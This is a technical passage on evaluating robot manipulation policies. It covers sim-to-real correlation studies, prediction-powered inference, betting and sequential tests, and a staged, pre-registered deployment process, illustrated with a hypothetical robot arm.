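Most of the high correlations come from policies trained on real demonstrations, with the simulator used only for testing. Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests for two common robots, and compared policies over about 1,500 trials. For six policies on Google's robot, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.92 across three types of task, with a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.056. Using the policies' errors on held-out demonstrations instead of simulated scores gave an average correlation of only 0.31. Three of the six were versions of one policy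 saved at the start of training, 15% of the way through and at the end, so some of the policies were very easy to tell apart.

SIMPLER also predicted a weakness before anyone had tested for it on the real robot. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one version of the arm's colours, but in none with the original colours, which had not been matched to the real arm. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the arm's colours. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in different gift papers and found that Octo-Base was again more sensitive than RT-1-X.

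Soft objects are harder to simulate than the mostly rigid ones in SIMPLER. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* rebuilds the scene from a phone scan as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour, a technique called Gaussian splatting. It models a toy or rope as small masses connected by springs, and adjusts the springs until the object moves as it does in a video of a person handling it. The researchers tested checkpoints of four types of policy, all trained only on real data, using 16 to 27 starting positions per task, matched between simulation and the real world. The table gives the Pearson correlations for the full simulator, two reduced versions and Isaac Lab, a standard simulator.

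| Simulator | Packing a plush toy | Routing a rope | Pushing a T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Without colour correction | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Without fitted physics | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Isaac Lab | not tested | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Colour mattered most for the block and physics for the toy, so a team can't assume that the same simulator improvement will help on every task. The full simulator also showed one policy getting worse with further training, which matters for choosing checkpoints. The policy's success at packing the toy peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the real robot. But the MMRV for the rope was 0.17, which means that, on average, a checkpoint's worst ranking mistake was against another whose real success rate differed by 17 percentage points.

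In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) took policies trained on real data and tested them on 120 simulated household tasks, with ten trials per task. They compared the results for four of the policies with those from RoboArena, a real-world benchmark that gives each policy an Elo rating, like those in chess. The two rankings matched exactly, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The Pearson correlation between the simulated scores and the Elo ratings was 0.68. The comparison didn't pair individual tasks or starting positions in simulation with real ones, and an Elo rating isn't a success rate, so the result supports only the overall ranking.

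When a study tests one policy on many tasks, the correlation between simulated and real success shows whether the simulator can distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, but not whether it can rank policies. *X2Real* (2026) tested one policy this way and found a correlation of 0.96 on general tasks, which fell to 0.74 with three precision tasks included. On one task, placing glasses on a shelf, the policy succeeded in 70% of real trials but in no simulated ones.

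Pooling results across tasks and policies can hide the fact that a simulator ranks policies wrongly. Suppose policy A succeeds in 90% of real trials on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, while policy B succeeds in 80% and 10%. In simulation, A succeeds in 80% and 10% of trials, and B in 90% and 20%. The correlation between simulated and real success rates across all four pairs is 0.96, yet B, the worse policy, scores higher in simulation on both tasks.

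### Simulators learned from video

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings of a robot to predict what its cameras will show after each action. To test a policy, a program shows it a starting image, passes the policy's action to the world model, and shows the policy the predicted next image. This continues until the task ends, and a person or another program then judges the resulting video. Nobody has to specify masses or friction, but errors can build up because each prediction feeds into the next.

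In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), Wang, Syed and colleagues trained a world model on about 600 recordings per task, which took one person around six hours to collect. They compared checkpoints of four types of policy on four real tasks, using 20 matched starts for each. Scores in the world model had a strong positive correlation with real scores, but were slightly too high on three of the tasks. All the policies had learned from real data, and all the starts came from the range the world model had trained on. *PlayWorld* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.88, using 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy.

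Several learned simulators make tasks too easy. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did, in a small test with five real trials for each task and policy. Adding recordings of failures to the training data can help. In *ProWorld* (2026), a line fitted to 12 combinations of policy and task implied that a policy that always fails in reality would succeed in about 18% of simulated trials. Adding failure data lowered this to 11%. The correlation between simulated and real scores barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.95, because correlation doesn't measure whether simulated scores are too high overall. Two other world models had correlations of 0.33 and 0.67 in the same comparison, so a good result for one world model doesn't mean another will do well.

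The highest correlation comes from a less demanding test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six general-purpose policies on 90 matched sessions each and found a correlation of 0.98, with an MMRV of 0.002. But the world model received the starting image and the policy's whole sequence of actions. A policy normally chooses each action in response to what it sees, so these sequences presumably came from earlier runs. The result shows that the model can predict the outcomes of given actions, but not that the policy would choose the same actions in response to the model's images.

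*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video world models using 324,000 short simulated segments, joined into longer trials. It found that what made a world model a good test was more how faithfully it followed the robot's actions over a long trial than how realistic its images looked over a short one. The best model can also depend on the task. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested six world models on two humanoid tasks, with four versions of a policy for each, and the most accurate model on one task was not always the most accurate on the other.

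### Why agreement can vanish among similar policies

A correlation depends on how different the policies are as well as on the simulator. Suppose a simulator ranks policies perfectly and its scores contain no noise. The real scores still contain sampling error, which limits the correlation a team can expect to measure to about

$$r_{\max}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}}$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of the policies' true real success rates and $\sigma_E$ is the typical sampling error in each measured one. With 20 real trials of a policy that succeeds about half the time, $\sigma_E$ is 11 points. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the expected correlation is about 0.91. If it is only 3 points, the expected correlation is about 0.26, even though the simulator is perfect. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation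 for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also warns that Pearson correlations can be unstable when policies have similar real success rates.

The simulator's own errors have the same effect. If the simulator overrates one policy by 5 points more than another, it will still order them correctly when their real scores differ by 25 points, but it may not when they differ by 3. For the nine navigation policies, the correlation between simulated and real path scores was 0.875 in the tuned simulator. For the five whose real scores lay between 0.58 and 0.66, the correlation calculated from the published scores is only about 0.55.

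*RoboDojo*, a larger study, scored ten methods in simulation and on real robots, but it used different tasks in each setting and trained each method separately on simulated and real demonstrations. It therefore tests whether a method that works well in simulation also works well on real robots, not whether a single trained policy keeps its score. Based on the published average scores, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real results is 0.70 and the rank correlation is 0.58. Without the best method and the two worst in reality, the rank correlation among the other seven is −0.21. The simulated benchmark could identify the strongest method and the weakest ones but gave no useful ranking of the rest.

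The MMRV for the same ten methods is about 0.045, slightly better than SIMPLER's 0.056, even though the simulated and real rankings agree only partly. The MMRV is low because the real scores range only from 0 to 23 out of 100, so even a serious ranking mistake involves methods whose real scores differ little. Anyone reporting an MMRV should therefore also give the range of real scores.

Some of the disagreement between simulated and real scores may come from the real tests. To check repeatability, *RoboDojo* evaluated three policies in three separate rounds, each with 180 real trials (ten on each of 18 tasks). The standard deviation of the overall success rate between rounds was at most 1.3 percentage points. Three rounds give only a rough estimate, so the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.7 to about 8 points. Two of the ten methods, GalaxeaVLA and Xiaomi-Robotics-0, had real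 success rates of 4.4% and 3.9%. The real tests could not reliably show which was better, so the simulator's reversed ranking of the two should not count against it.

Results on single tasks varied much more. One policy's success rate at putting objects in a safe had a standard deviation of 23.1 points between rounds, the same as if it had succeeded 2, 2 and 6 times out of ten. Other tasks had a standard deviation of zero, in some cases probably because the policies never succeeded. A team that compares simulated and real success on each task using ten real trials may mostly be measuring noise in the real results.

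### Testing the simulator behind the invented arm

The high correlations for policies trained on real data don't necessarily apply to the invented arm, which was trained in simulation. A policy trained only on real demonstrations may score lower in simulation because the images or contact forces are unfamiliar, but it can't have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. Policies trained in the simulator may exploit those errors to different degrees, so ranking them by simulated score can give the wrong order, as happened with the robots that slid along walls.

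The team therefore needs to test its simulator on policies from its own training process. It could choose eight, including early and late checkpoints from several training seeds, and run each 30 times on the real arm from matched starting positions, for a total of 240 supervised placements. If the eight policies were independent, a measured correlation of 0.9 would be compatible with a true correlation from 0.53 to 0.98. With only six policies, the range would be 0.33 to 0.99. Several of the eight should be about as good as the policies the team will have to choose between, because telling a beginner from an expert would be little evidence that the simulator can rank those policies.

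Suppose the comparison shows a correlation of 0.9 overall and a reasonable ranking among the best policies. The team could then use its simulator to drop weak checkpoints and spend its real trials on the rest. It still couldn't conclude that a policy averaging 96 in simulation will average close to 96 on the real arm. The correlation could still be 0.9 if all eight policies scored about 10 points lower in reality than in simulation, and the team would then have to correct for the difference before comparing a policy's simulated score with its requirement.

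## Estimating real performance from few real and many simulated trials

The simplest way to estimate a policy's performance on the real robot is to use only real trials. Suppose the team with the invented arm makes 20 real placements, and 17 of them score at least 80, the threshold for success. The measured success rate is 85%, but with only 20 trials, it could differ a lot from the true rate by chance.

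An exact 95% interval uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes. Its lower end $p_L$ is the success rate at which 17 or more successes would have a 2.5% chance. Its upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which 17 or fewer would:

$$\sum_{k=17}^{20}\binom{20}{k}p_L^{k}(1-p_L)^{20-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{17}\binom{20}{k}p_U^{k}(1-p_U)^{20-k}=0.025$$

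If a policy succeeds in 17 of 20 real trials, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 62% to 97%. The usual approximation, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly with so few trials. It gives 69% to 101%, although a success rate can't exceed 100%. Even with 20 successes out of 20, the lower limit of the exact interval would be only 83%. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, it takes about 100 real trials to guarantee a margin of ten percentage points either way.

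The interval estimates the average success rate under the conditions tested. Suppose half of all placements are in the centre of the tray, where the arm succeeds 95% of the time, and half are near the edge, where it succeeds 65% of the time. Its true success rate is 80%. If the operator tests only the centre, more trials will narrow the interval around 95%, which is the wrong value. The team should therefore have a program draw positions and parts at random, in the proportions it expects in production. The trials should also be independent, which is why Mahboob and colleagues restarted their arm and let it cool for at least a minute between trials.

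### Correcting a large simulated average

Simulated trials can make the interval narrower if the team knows how far they are off. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining a few expensive measurements with many cheap predictions of them. It relies on an identity. If $Y$ is the real score under some randomly drawn conditions and $f$ is the simulated score under the same conditions, then

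$$\mathbb{E}[Y]=\mathbb{E}[f]+\mathbb{E}[Y-f]$$

The team can estimate the first term from a very large number $N$ of simulated trials. For the second, it runs $n$ real trials, repeats each one in the simulator from the same starting state, and averages the differences:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

Suppose the arm's 20 real placements average 88.0, their simulated counterparts average 95.6, and 5,000 other simulated placements average 96.0. The correction is 88.0 − 95.6 = −7.6, so the estimate is 96.0 − 7.6 = 88.4. This is slightly above the real average because the 20 starting positions were slightly harder than usual, judging by their lower simulated average. Simulated scores can be too high by any amount without biasing the estimate, because the correction removes the average error.

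Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of this estimate as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f}{n}$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of real and simulated scores, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The first term nearly vanishes when $N$ is large. The second is the variance of the paired differences divided by $n$, and more simulation doesn't reduce it. The plain real average has variance $\sigma_Y^2/n$, so simulation helps only if the differences vary less than the real scores do.

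If the correlation is weak, the differences can vary more than the real scores, and the team would have done better without the simulator. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this by giving the simulated scores a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar{\tilde f}-\bar f)$$

where $\bar Y$ and $\bar f$ are the averages over the pairs and $\bar{\tilde f}$ is the average over the other simulated trials. A weight of 0 gives the plain real average, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. With the best weight, the variance is

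$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*})=\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.59 and unlimited simulation, the variance of the combined estimate is $1-0.59^2=0.65$ times the variance of the real average. Simulation can therefore cut the team's variance by at most 35%, which would make its 20 real trials as informative as about 20/0.65 = 31 real trials without simulation.

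The best weight can be greater than 1. Suppose the arm's scores have a standard deviation of 6 in reality and 1.5 in simulation, and the correlation is 0.59. The best weight is then 0.59 × 6/1.5 ≈ 2.4, because a one-point difference between starting positions in simulation goes with a 2.4-point difference in reality. The original method, which fixes the weight at 1, would cut the variance by only 23%.

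This correlation is measured across trials of a single policy, so it can be low even when the simulator ranks policies well. Simulated scores that vary little across trials can give little information about which conditions are hard. If a policy gets the same score in every simulated trial, $\bar{\tilde f}$ and $\bar f$ are equal, and the estimate is just the real average.

Pass/fail scores can look more informative than they are. Suppose the arm succeeds in 85% of real placements, and the simulator correctly predicts 98% of the successes and 40% of the failures. The simulator is right 89% of the time, but the correlation between simulated and real outcomes is only 0.51, so using it cuts the variance of the estimated real success rate by at most 26%.

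### The price of estimating the weight

Angelopoulos and colleagues' claim that their weighted intervals always improve on those from real data alone holds for large samples. With few real trials, a team may get the best weight badly wrong, because it has to estimate that weight from the same trials it uses to estimate the average.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for the precision lost by estimating the weight from the same trials, assuming normally distributed scores and unlimited simulation. With $n$ real trials, the weighted estimate beats the plain average only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 trials. The table uses this formula to show how many real trials 20 pairs are worth. In the last column, the team estimates the weight from one half of the pairs, applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages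 the two results.

| Correlation | Best weight known | Weight from all 20 pairs | Weight from separate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.59 | 31 | 28 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 105 | 70 | 51 |

Using all 20 pairs for both purposes looks better in the table, but the standard formula then always gives a narrower interval than the real trials alone would, even when the estimate is less accurate. In a test on protein data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 measurements, Mani and colleagues found that such intervals contained the true average only 87% of the time, less often than the ordinary intervals. Splitting the pairs avoided this problem.

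A team can also try to raise the correlation. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to predict the real score from the simulated score and from features of the situation, such as the layout of a road. However, pairs used to train the model can't also be used in the estimate. If the arm team spent 10 of its 20 pairs on training, the correlation would have to rise from 0.59 to about 0.82 for the estimate to be as precise as it was with all 20. Training on pairs from earlier policies would leave all 20 for the estimate, but would only work if the same relationship still held. *X4Val* (2026) extends the approach to simulated data without matching real trials, but it still needs some real results for training.

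### SureSim on a real arm

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* applies prediction-powered inference to robot manipulation in a method called SureSim. Its confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials if the scores lie between known limits and the trials are independent draws from the same conditions.

The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. A real Franka arm had to pick up each object and put it on a plate or in a box, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. They tested two policies, one trained only on 200 demonstrations with a toy tomato and the other π0, a large pretrained model that they fine-tuned on seven objects. They drew 60 paired tests at random, supplemented them with up to 700 or about 2,100 simulated tests with other objects, and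 computed a 90% interval. They repeated this with 100 random draws and calculated how many real trials alone would have given an equally narrow interval.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
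| π0, three of those positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The two π0 cases differ only in that one includes a fourth starting position, which was harder both in simulation and in reality. When this position was included, the simulator could predict some of the variation in real scores. Without it, π0 nearly always succeeded, and the simulator could not predict the few failures. The differences between simulated and real scores then varied twice as much as the real scores, so no amount of simulation helped. A policy that is almost ready for deployment is likely to resemble the third case more than the first.

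The savings are smaller than one would expect from the variances. For the tomato policy, the differences had about half the variance of the real scores, but the average interval shrank by only 14%, from 0.187 to 0.16. This is probably partly because guaranteed intervals have to allow for unlikely extreme scores, and the correction widens the range of possible values.

The extra simulated objects came from a public library, not from the collection used in the real tests. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects but 0.77 on the library objects. The method treats such a difference as chance in the choice of pairs, so it would lower the estimate of real performance from about 0.83 to 0.78. But these are averages over 100 draws, so the library objects may have been harder. In that case the correction introduces an error that the interval's guarantee does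 not cover. The invented team can avoid this by drawing the conditions for all its simulated trials first and then picking 20 at random to repeat on the real arm.

### Betting on real trials

Mahboob and colleagues use simulated scores only to determine how much each real trial counts, and don't include the scores directly in their estimate.

The method starts with a bank of simulators, each of which predicts an average score and a variance. Before each real trial, a program combines these into an overall prediction $m_t$ with variance $v_t$, giving more influence to simulators that have predicted earlier real scores well. It then bets on whether the next real score will fall above or below the running estimate $\theta_{t-1}$. The size of the bet is

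$$b_t=\min\left(1,\;\kappa\,\frac{|m_t-\theta_{t-1}|}{v_t}\right)$$

where $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, makes the bets more or less cautious. After the trial, the program updates its estimate to the average of the real scores $x_t$, weighted by the bets:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{bet}}=\sum_t w_t x_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{b_t}{\sum_j b_j}$$

If all the bets are equal, this is the plain average. Mahboob and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the plain average of $n$ trials exactly when

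$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}-\sum_t w_t^2\sigma_t^2\;>\;\Big[\sum_t w_t\,\delta(w_t)\Big]^2$$

The left side is the reduction in variance, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the real scores and $\sigma_t^2$ is their variance given the weight. The right side is the squared bias, where $\delta(w_t)$ is how far the average score with that weight is from the true mean.

This condition is hard to meet. If the trials are independent and the weights don't depend on the results, every $\sigma_t^2$ equals $\sigma^2$, and unequal weights only add variance. For example, counting half of 20 trials twice as much as the rest raises the variance by 11%. Any gain must therefore come from how later bets respond to earlier results. The bets are large when the running estimate is far from the simulators' prediction and small when it is close, so the estimate moves less as it nears the prediction. In effect, the method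 pulls the estimate towards the prediction, which helps if the prediction is near the truth and can hurt if it isn't.

The experiments fit this reading. An ideal version of the method consistently beat the plain average, but it set its bets using the true mean, which no team would know. The practical version had mixed results on artificial data. A bank of 172 artificial score distributions generally did best, but a bank of 35 often beat one of 94, and results depended on how quickly the program adjusted the weight it gave each simulator.

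In the hardware experiment, a low-cost arm moved a small bucket to a target about 10 cm away, and cameras measured the placement error. The banks were the same artificial distributions, unrelated to the robot or the task. Most of them gave more accurate estimates than the plain average, particularly in later trials, but one deliberately skewed bank did not. The comparison used 90 runs of 30 trials each, all drawn from the same 119 trials, and neighbouring runs shared 29 trials. At most three of the runs have no trials in common, so the advantage could be specific to this set of trials.

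In a third experiment, a simulated humanoid with fixed settings stood in for the real robot. A bank of ten simulators with randomized settings gave worse estimates than the artificial distributions at first, but better ones in later rounds. This suggests that a relevant simulator is still useful.

To check whether the bets are working, the program tracks its "wealth", which starts at 1 and grows when a bet is right. If the bets have no real advantage, the chance that wealth ends at 20 or more is at most 5%. Mahboob and colleagues warn that wealth of 20 doesn't mean a 95% chance of beating the plain average. They also can't guarantee how close the practical bets come to the ideal ones. Their estimate has no interval, but a later note, *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* by Chen and Weng (2026), tries to supply one.

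### Stopping early without fooling oneself

With an ordinary test, a team can't safely stop its real trials as soon as the answer seems clear, because the stated error rate holds only if the team looks at the data once. Each further look adds another chance of a lucky result, just as repeating a zero-failure test does. For normally distributed scores, looking after each of five equal batches raises the error rate from 5% to 14%, 20 looks raise it to 25%, and a team that keeps going until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by chance.

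A sequential test uses a stricter threshold so that a team can check the results after every trial. Suppose the invented team wants evidence that the arm's real success rate is above 70%. It starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1.3 after each success and by 0.3 after each failure. If the true rate is exactly 70%, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1, and if the rate is lower, the multiplier averages less than 1. The evidence value therefore grows on average only if the true rate is above 70%.

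Suppose the team stops as soon as the value reaches 20. If the arm is no better than 70%, the average value at the end of the test is at most 1. The value can then reach 20 in at most one test out of 20, since otherwise those tests alone would push the average above 1. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however often the team checks the value. In general, a threshold of $1/\alpha$ keeps the error rate at or below $\alpha$.

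Twelve successes in a row bring the value to 23, so the team can stop there. An ordinary test with a fixed number of trials would need only nine successes out of nine. The three extra trials are needed because the team can check the results at any time. With 17 successes out of 20, the value ends at only 2.3, which is consistent with the exact interval's lower end of 62%. The team could then keep testing, which would not be valid with an ordinary test.

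Stopping a test early because the results look good makes the measured success rate too high on average, since the test tends to stop on a lucky streak. To report the rate as well as the decision, the team needs a confidence interval that remains valid at every stopping point.

### Comparing two policies with N-SCORE

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use the same principle to test whether a new policy is better than an old one. Their method, N-SCORE, works with any score between 0 and 1. After each pair of trials, it updates the evidence value $X$:

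$$X_{n+1}=X_n\,\big(1+\xi_n\,(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big)$$

where $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the scores of the new and old policies. If the new policy is no better, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the team can declare it better when $X$ reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of error. The factor $\xi_n$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each result counts. N-SCORE chooses it from the earlier results to make the evidence grow as fast as possible, but never from the pair it is about to count, since that would invalidate the guarantee.

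Snyder and colleagues applied several sequential tests to trials that the TRI LBM Team had already run to compare pretrained policies with policies trained from scratch. The table shows how many trials each test would have used across five real tasks and five simulated ones. If a test never reached a decision on a task, its total includes all of that task's trials.

| Method and type of score | Real trials | Simulated trials |
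|---|---|---|
| All trials, no early stopping | 500 | 2,000 |
| STEP, pass/fail | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE, pass/fail | 388 | 1,488 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 286 | 598 |
| WSR, partial credit | 260 | 604 |

Much of the saving came from partial credit. On a simulated fruit-sorting task, N-SCORE needed 18 pairs of trials with partial credit and 98 with pass/fail scores. STEP, an earlier test designed for pass/fail scores, is the better choice for them. WSR, an older general-purpose test, needed slightly fewer real trials than N-SCORE here, but N-SCORE was faster on average in larger tests on artificial data and simulated control tasks.

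N-SCORE also works for more than two policies if the team divides the allowed error rate among the comparisons. It needed about 1,420 of roughly 2,560 trials to rank four policies from the real-world benchmark RoboArena. It could drop the worst policy after 18 trials, but separating policies with more similar performance took hundreds.

Partial credit affects what the comparison measures as well as how quickly it reaches a result. If one policy always completes half the task and another completes all of it 40% of the time and otherwise does nothing, the first has the higher average score but never succeeds. The team should therefore fix its scoring rules before testing and check that higher scores reflect the performance it needs. N-SCORE also assumes that trials are independent and that conditions don't drift, so a gripper that wears down during the test would weaken the guarantee. If the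 evidence never reaches 20, the policies may be equally good or the team may have run too few trials. One real task in the comparison remained undecided after 50 trials of each policy.

### Averages and rare failures

All these methods estimate or compare averages, and 20 real trials are too few to rule out rare failures. If all 20 real placements succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 14%, or about 1,400 failures a month at the hypothetical team's planned volume. Even if simulation made those 20 trials as informative as 31 real trials, the bound would be 9%.

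Prediction-powered inference can make this problem harder to see. Suppose all 20 real placements and their simulated counterparts succeed, and 30,000 other simulated trials contain three failures. Every paired difference is zero, so the correction and its estimated variance are both zero. The large-sample formula then estimates the real failure rate at 0.01%, with a margin of about 0.01 percentage points. But an arm that fails in 10% of real placements has a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20. The formula treats 20 trials without a failure as proof that the simulator is right. SureSim's intervals would stay much wider, because their guarantee doesn't depend on the estimated variance being correct.

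Luo and colleagues say their method covers only part of what a team must validate. The team still has to measure the worst outcomes and test known failure modes separately.

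## Deciding to deploy and widening use in stages

A policy can pass one kind of test and fail another, so a team has to combine several kinds. Before seeing any results, the team should decide which tests to run, in what order, and what score counts as a pass on each.

Deciding to deploy starts with writing down the requirement and the conditions in which the policy has to meet it. Suppose the team with the hypothetical arm requires at least 95% of placements to score 80 or more, and accepts at most one collision in 10,000 placements, or about one a month. The requirement covers parts from the current supplier, normal workshop lighting, and trays within a measured range of friction. The team also names a fallback, the slow hand-written controller that places the parts today. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) calls such a list a deployment contract. Its version specifies the mix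 of conditions, the highest acceptable failure probability, the acceptable chance of wrongly approving a policy, and the fallback controller.

The team next sets the pass marks, and does so before testing, because afterward it can easily settle on marks the policy already meets. For the real-world trials, it has to choose how many placements to run and how many failures to allow. Each test in the table has at most a 5% chance of approving a policy whose true success rate is 95% or lower.

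| Failures allowed | Real placements needed | Chance that a policy with 99% success passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The shortest test, with 59 placements, would reject a very good policy almost half the time. The team can't switch to 93 placements after a failure, because that would give a bad policy a second chance to pass.

The order of the checks matters because retraining produces a new policy, and the team then has to repeat the earlier checks. It makes sense to begin with the cheap checks that are most likely to find a fault. The invented team might use this order:

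| Check | Pass mark | If the policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated trials in the usual setting | Average of at least 90, no collisions | Train more |
| Simulated trials with other frictions, masses and delays, and in a second physics engine | Average of at least 90 in every setting that occurs in the workshop | Look for simulator errors, then retrain or exclude the setting |
| 30,000 new simulated trials of the chosen checkpoint | No collisions | Replay the collision, fix its cause and restart the count |
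| A week of computing commands without controlling the arm | All commands on time and within the arm's limits | Fix the software or sensors, or retrain |
| 124 supervised real placements | At most two scores below 80, no collisions | Find what the simulator missed, then retrain |
| Release in stages | No collisions, no rise in misplaced parts | Return to the fallback |

A search for failures, such as adaptive stress testing, belongs before the 30,000 trials, since any fault it finds would restart the count.

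For each check, the team should record the versions of the policy and simulator, the pass mark, the result and who made the decision. Ideally that person did not train the policy and has the authority to stop the release. The record should include failed attempts, since a pass is weaker evidence after repeated tries.

### The verdict on the arm

The invented arm has completed only the first check. Its fifty trials averaged 96 without a collision, which is good enough to continue testing but not to deploy. Those results are compatible with a collision rate of up to 5.8%, 580 times the limit, and the trials covered only one set of simulator settings and no real placements. The decision is to keep testing the policy unchanged, because nobody has found a fault that more training could fix and a retrained version would have to start again from the first check.

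Results from earlier examples would change this verdict. If the arm averaged 62 on slippery trays, and such trays occur in the workshop, it would fail the second check, and the team would have to retrain it or keep slippery trays away from it. If only 17 of the first 20 real placements succeeded, the team could stop the real test there, because three placements would have failed and the test allows only two failures in 124 placements.

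Even if the policy passes every check before release, the team won't yet have confirmed that it meets the collision requirement. With no collisions in 124 real placements, the upper confidence bound on the real collision rate is 2.4%, or 240 a month. The 30,000 simulated trials give a much tighter bound, but only for the simulated arm. The remaining evidence has to come from real use, so the team needs to limit the damage a collision can do during that use.

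### First runs on hardware

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) clearly describes how the researchers moved from simulation to a real robot. They compared five methods for teaching a wheeled robot to reach a goal past two obstacles. The policies learned from 114 recordings of a person driving the robot with a joystick, so the simulator served only as a check before the real runs. It was a simple two-dimensional model with the same layout as the real arena, and the researchers used the recordings to match the simulated robot's movements to the real robot's.

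The researchers tested each method in 250 simulated trials, 50 for each of five training seeds, from slightly different starting positions. They then ran one checkpoint from each method ten times on the real robot. The robot can travel at 3 metres per second, but they limited it to 1.6. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so this reduced the energy of the worst possible crash by about 72%.

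The DexDICE policy reached the goal in all ten real runs and always kept the set safety distance from obstacles. Three other methods each succeeded eight times, and the fifth succeeded six times, with collisions. The policy that collided had also gone through the simulated check, but the protocol gives no pass mark for that check, so it is unclear whether a stricter one would have kept this policy off the real robot. Even the DexDICE policy's ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

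*RoboStep* and *Booster Lab* also run checks in simulation before moving to hardware, but such checks can miss large differences, as they did with Curcio and colleagues' drone controllers.

For its first real placements, the hypothetical team could run the arm at a quarter of its normal speed and with a low force limit, using cheap parts and keeping an operator at the stop button. A separate program should enforce the limits so that they hold whatever the policy commands. But if that program slows the arm, the arm will lag behind the positions the policy expects, so the team should first simulate the arm with the same limits.

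Slow placements can't count towards the 124, because a policy that works at one speed may fail at another. For example, a part that stays put in the gripper at quarter speed may slip at full speed. The team should treat each increase in speed as a new condition and test it under supervision.

### Testing a replacement on the current policy's data

If a safe policy is already running, a team can learn about its replacement before the replacement has moved the robot. In November 2026, Tangri and Calliess published a method for this called Dejavu. It works as follows:

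1. The team trains a candidate in simulation, starting from the current policy. A penalty discourages the candidate from choosing actions with very different probabilities. The team then freezes it.
2. The current policy keeps working as usual, and the team records what it sensed, what it did and what costs it incurred.
3. A program reweights the recorded costs according to how likely the candidate would have been to take the same actions.
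4. From the reweighted costs, the program computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average real cost.
5. If the bound is within the cost limit, the team deploys the candidate. Otherwise it collects more data, until it reaches a set maximum or the program calculates that the candidate is unlikely to pass.

The reweighting is a form of importance sampling. Suppose the invented arm's current policy approaches the tray slowly in 80 of 100 placements and fast in 20. It misplaces four parts on slow approaches and three on fast ones. A candidate that uses each approach half the time is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as likely to go slowly and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as likely to go fast. Weighting each failure by the ratio for its approach gives the candidate an estimated failure rate of (4 × 0.625 + 3 × 2.5)/100 = 10%, compared with 7% for the current policy.

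A real trajectory contains many actions, so the program multiplies their ratios. For each trajectory it computes

$$X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\,\min\left(\rho_{\max},\;\prod_{i\le t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}\right)c_t$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the candidate, $\pi$ is the current policy, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, and $\gamma$ makes later costs count slightly less. The cap $\rho_{\max}$ prevents a few trajectories with huge weights from dominating. Recording stops after $H$ steps, so the program subtracts the largest cost that could still follow from the cost limit, which gives an adjusted limit.

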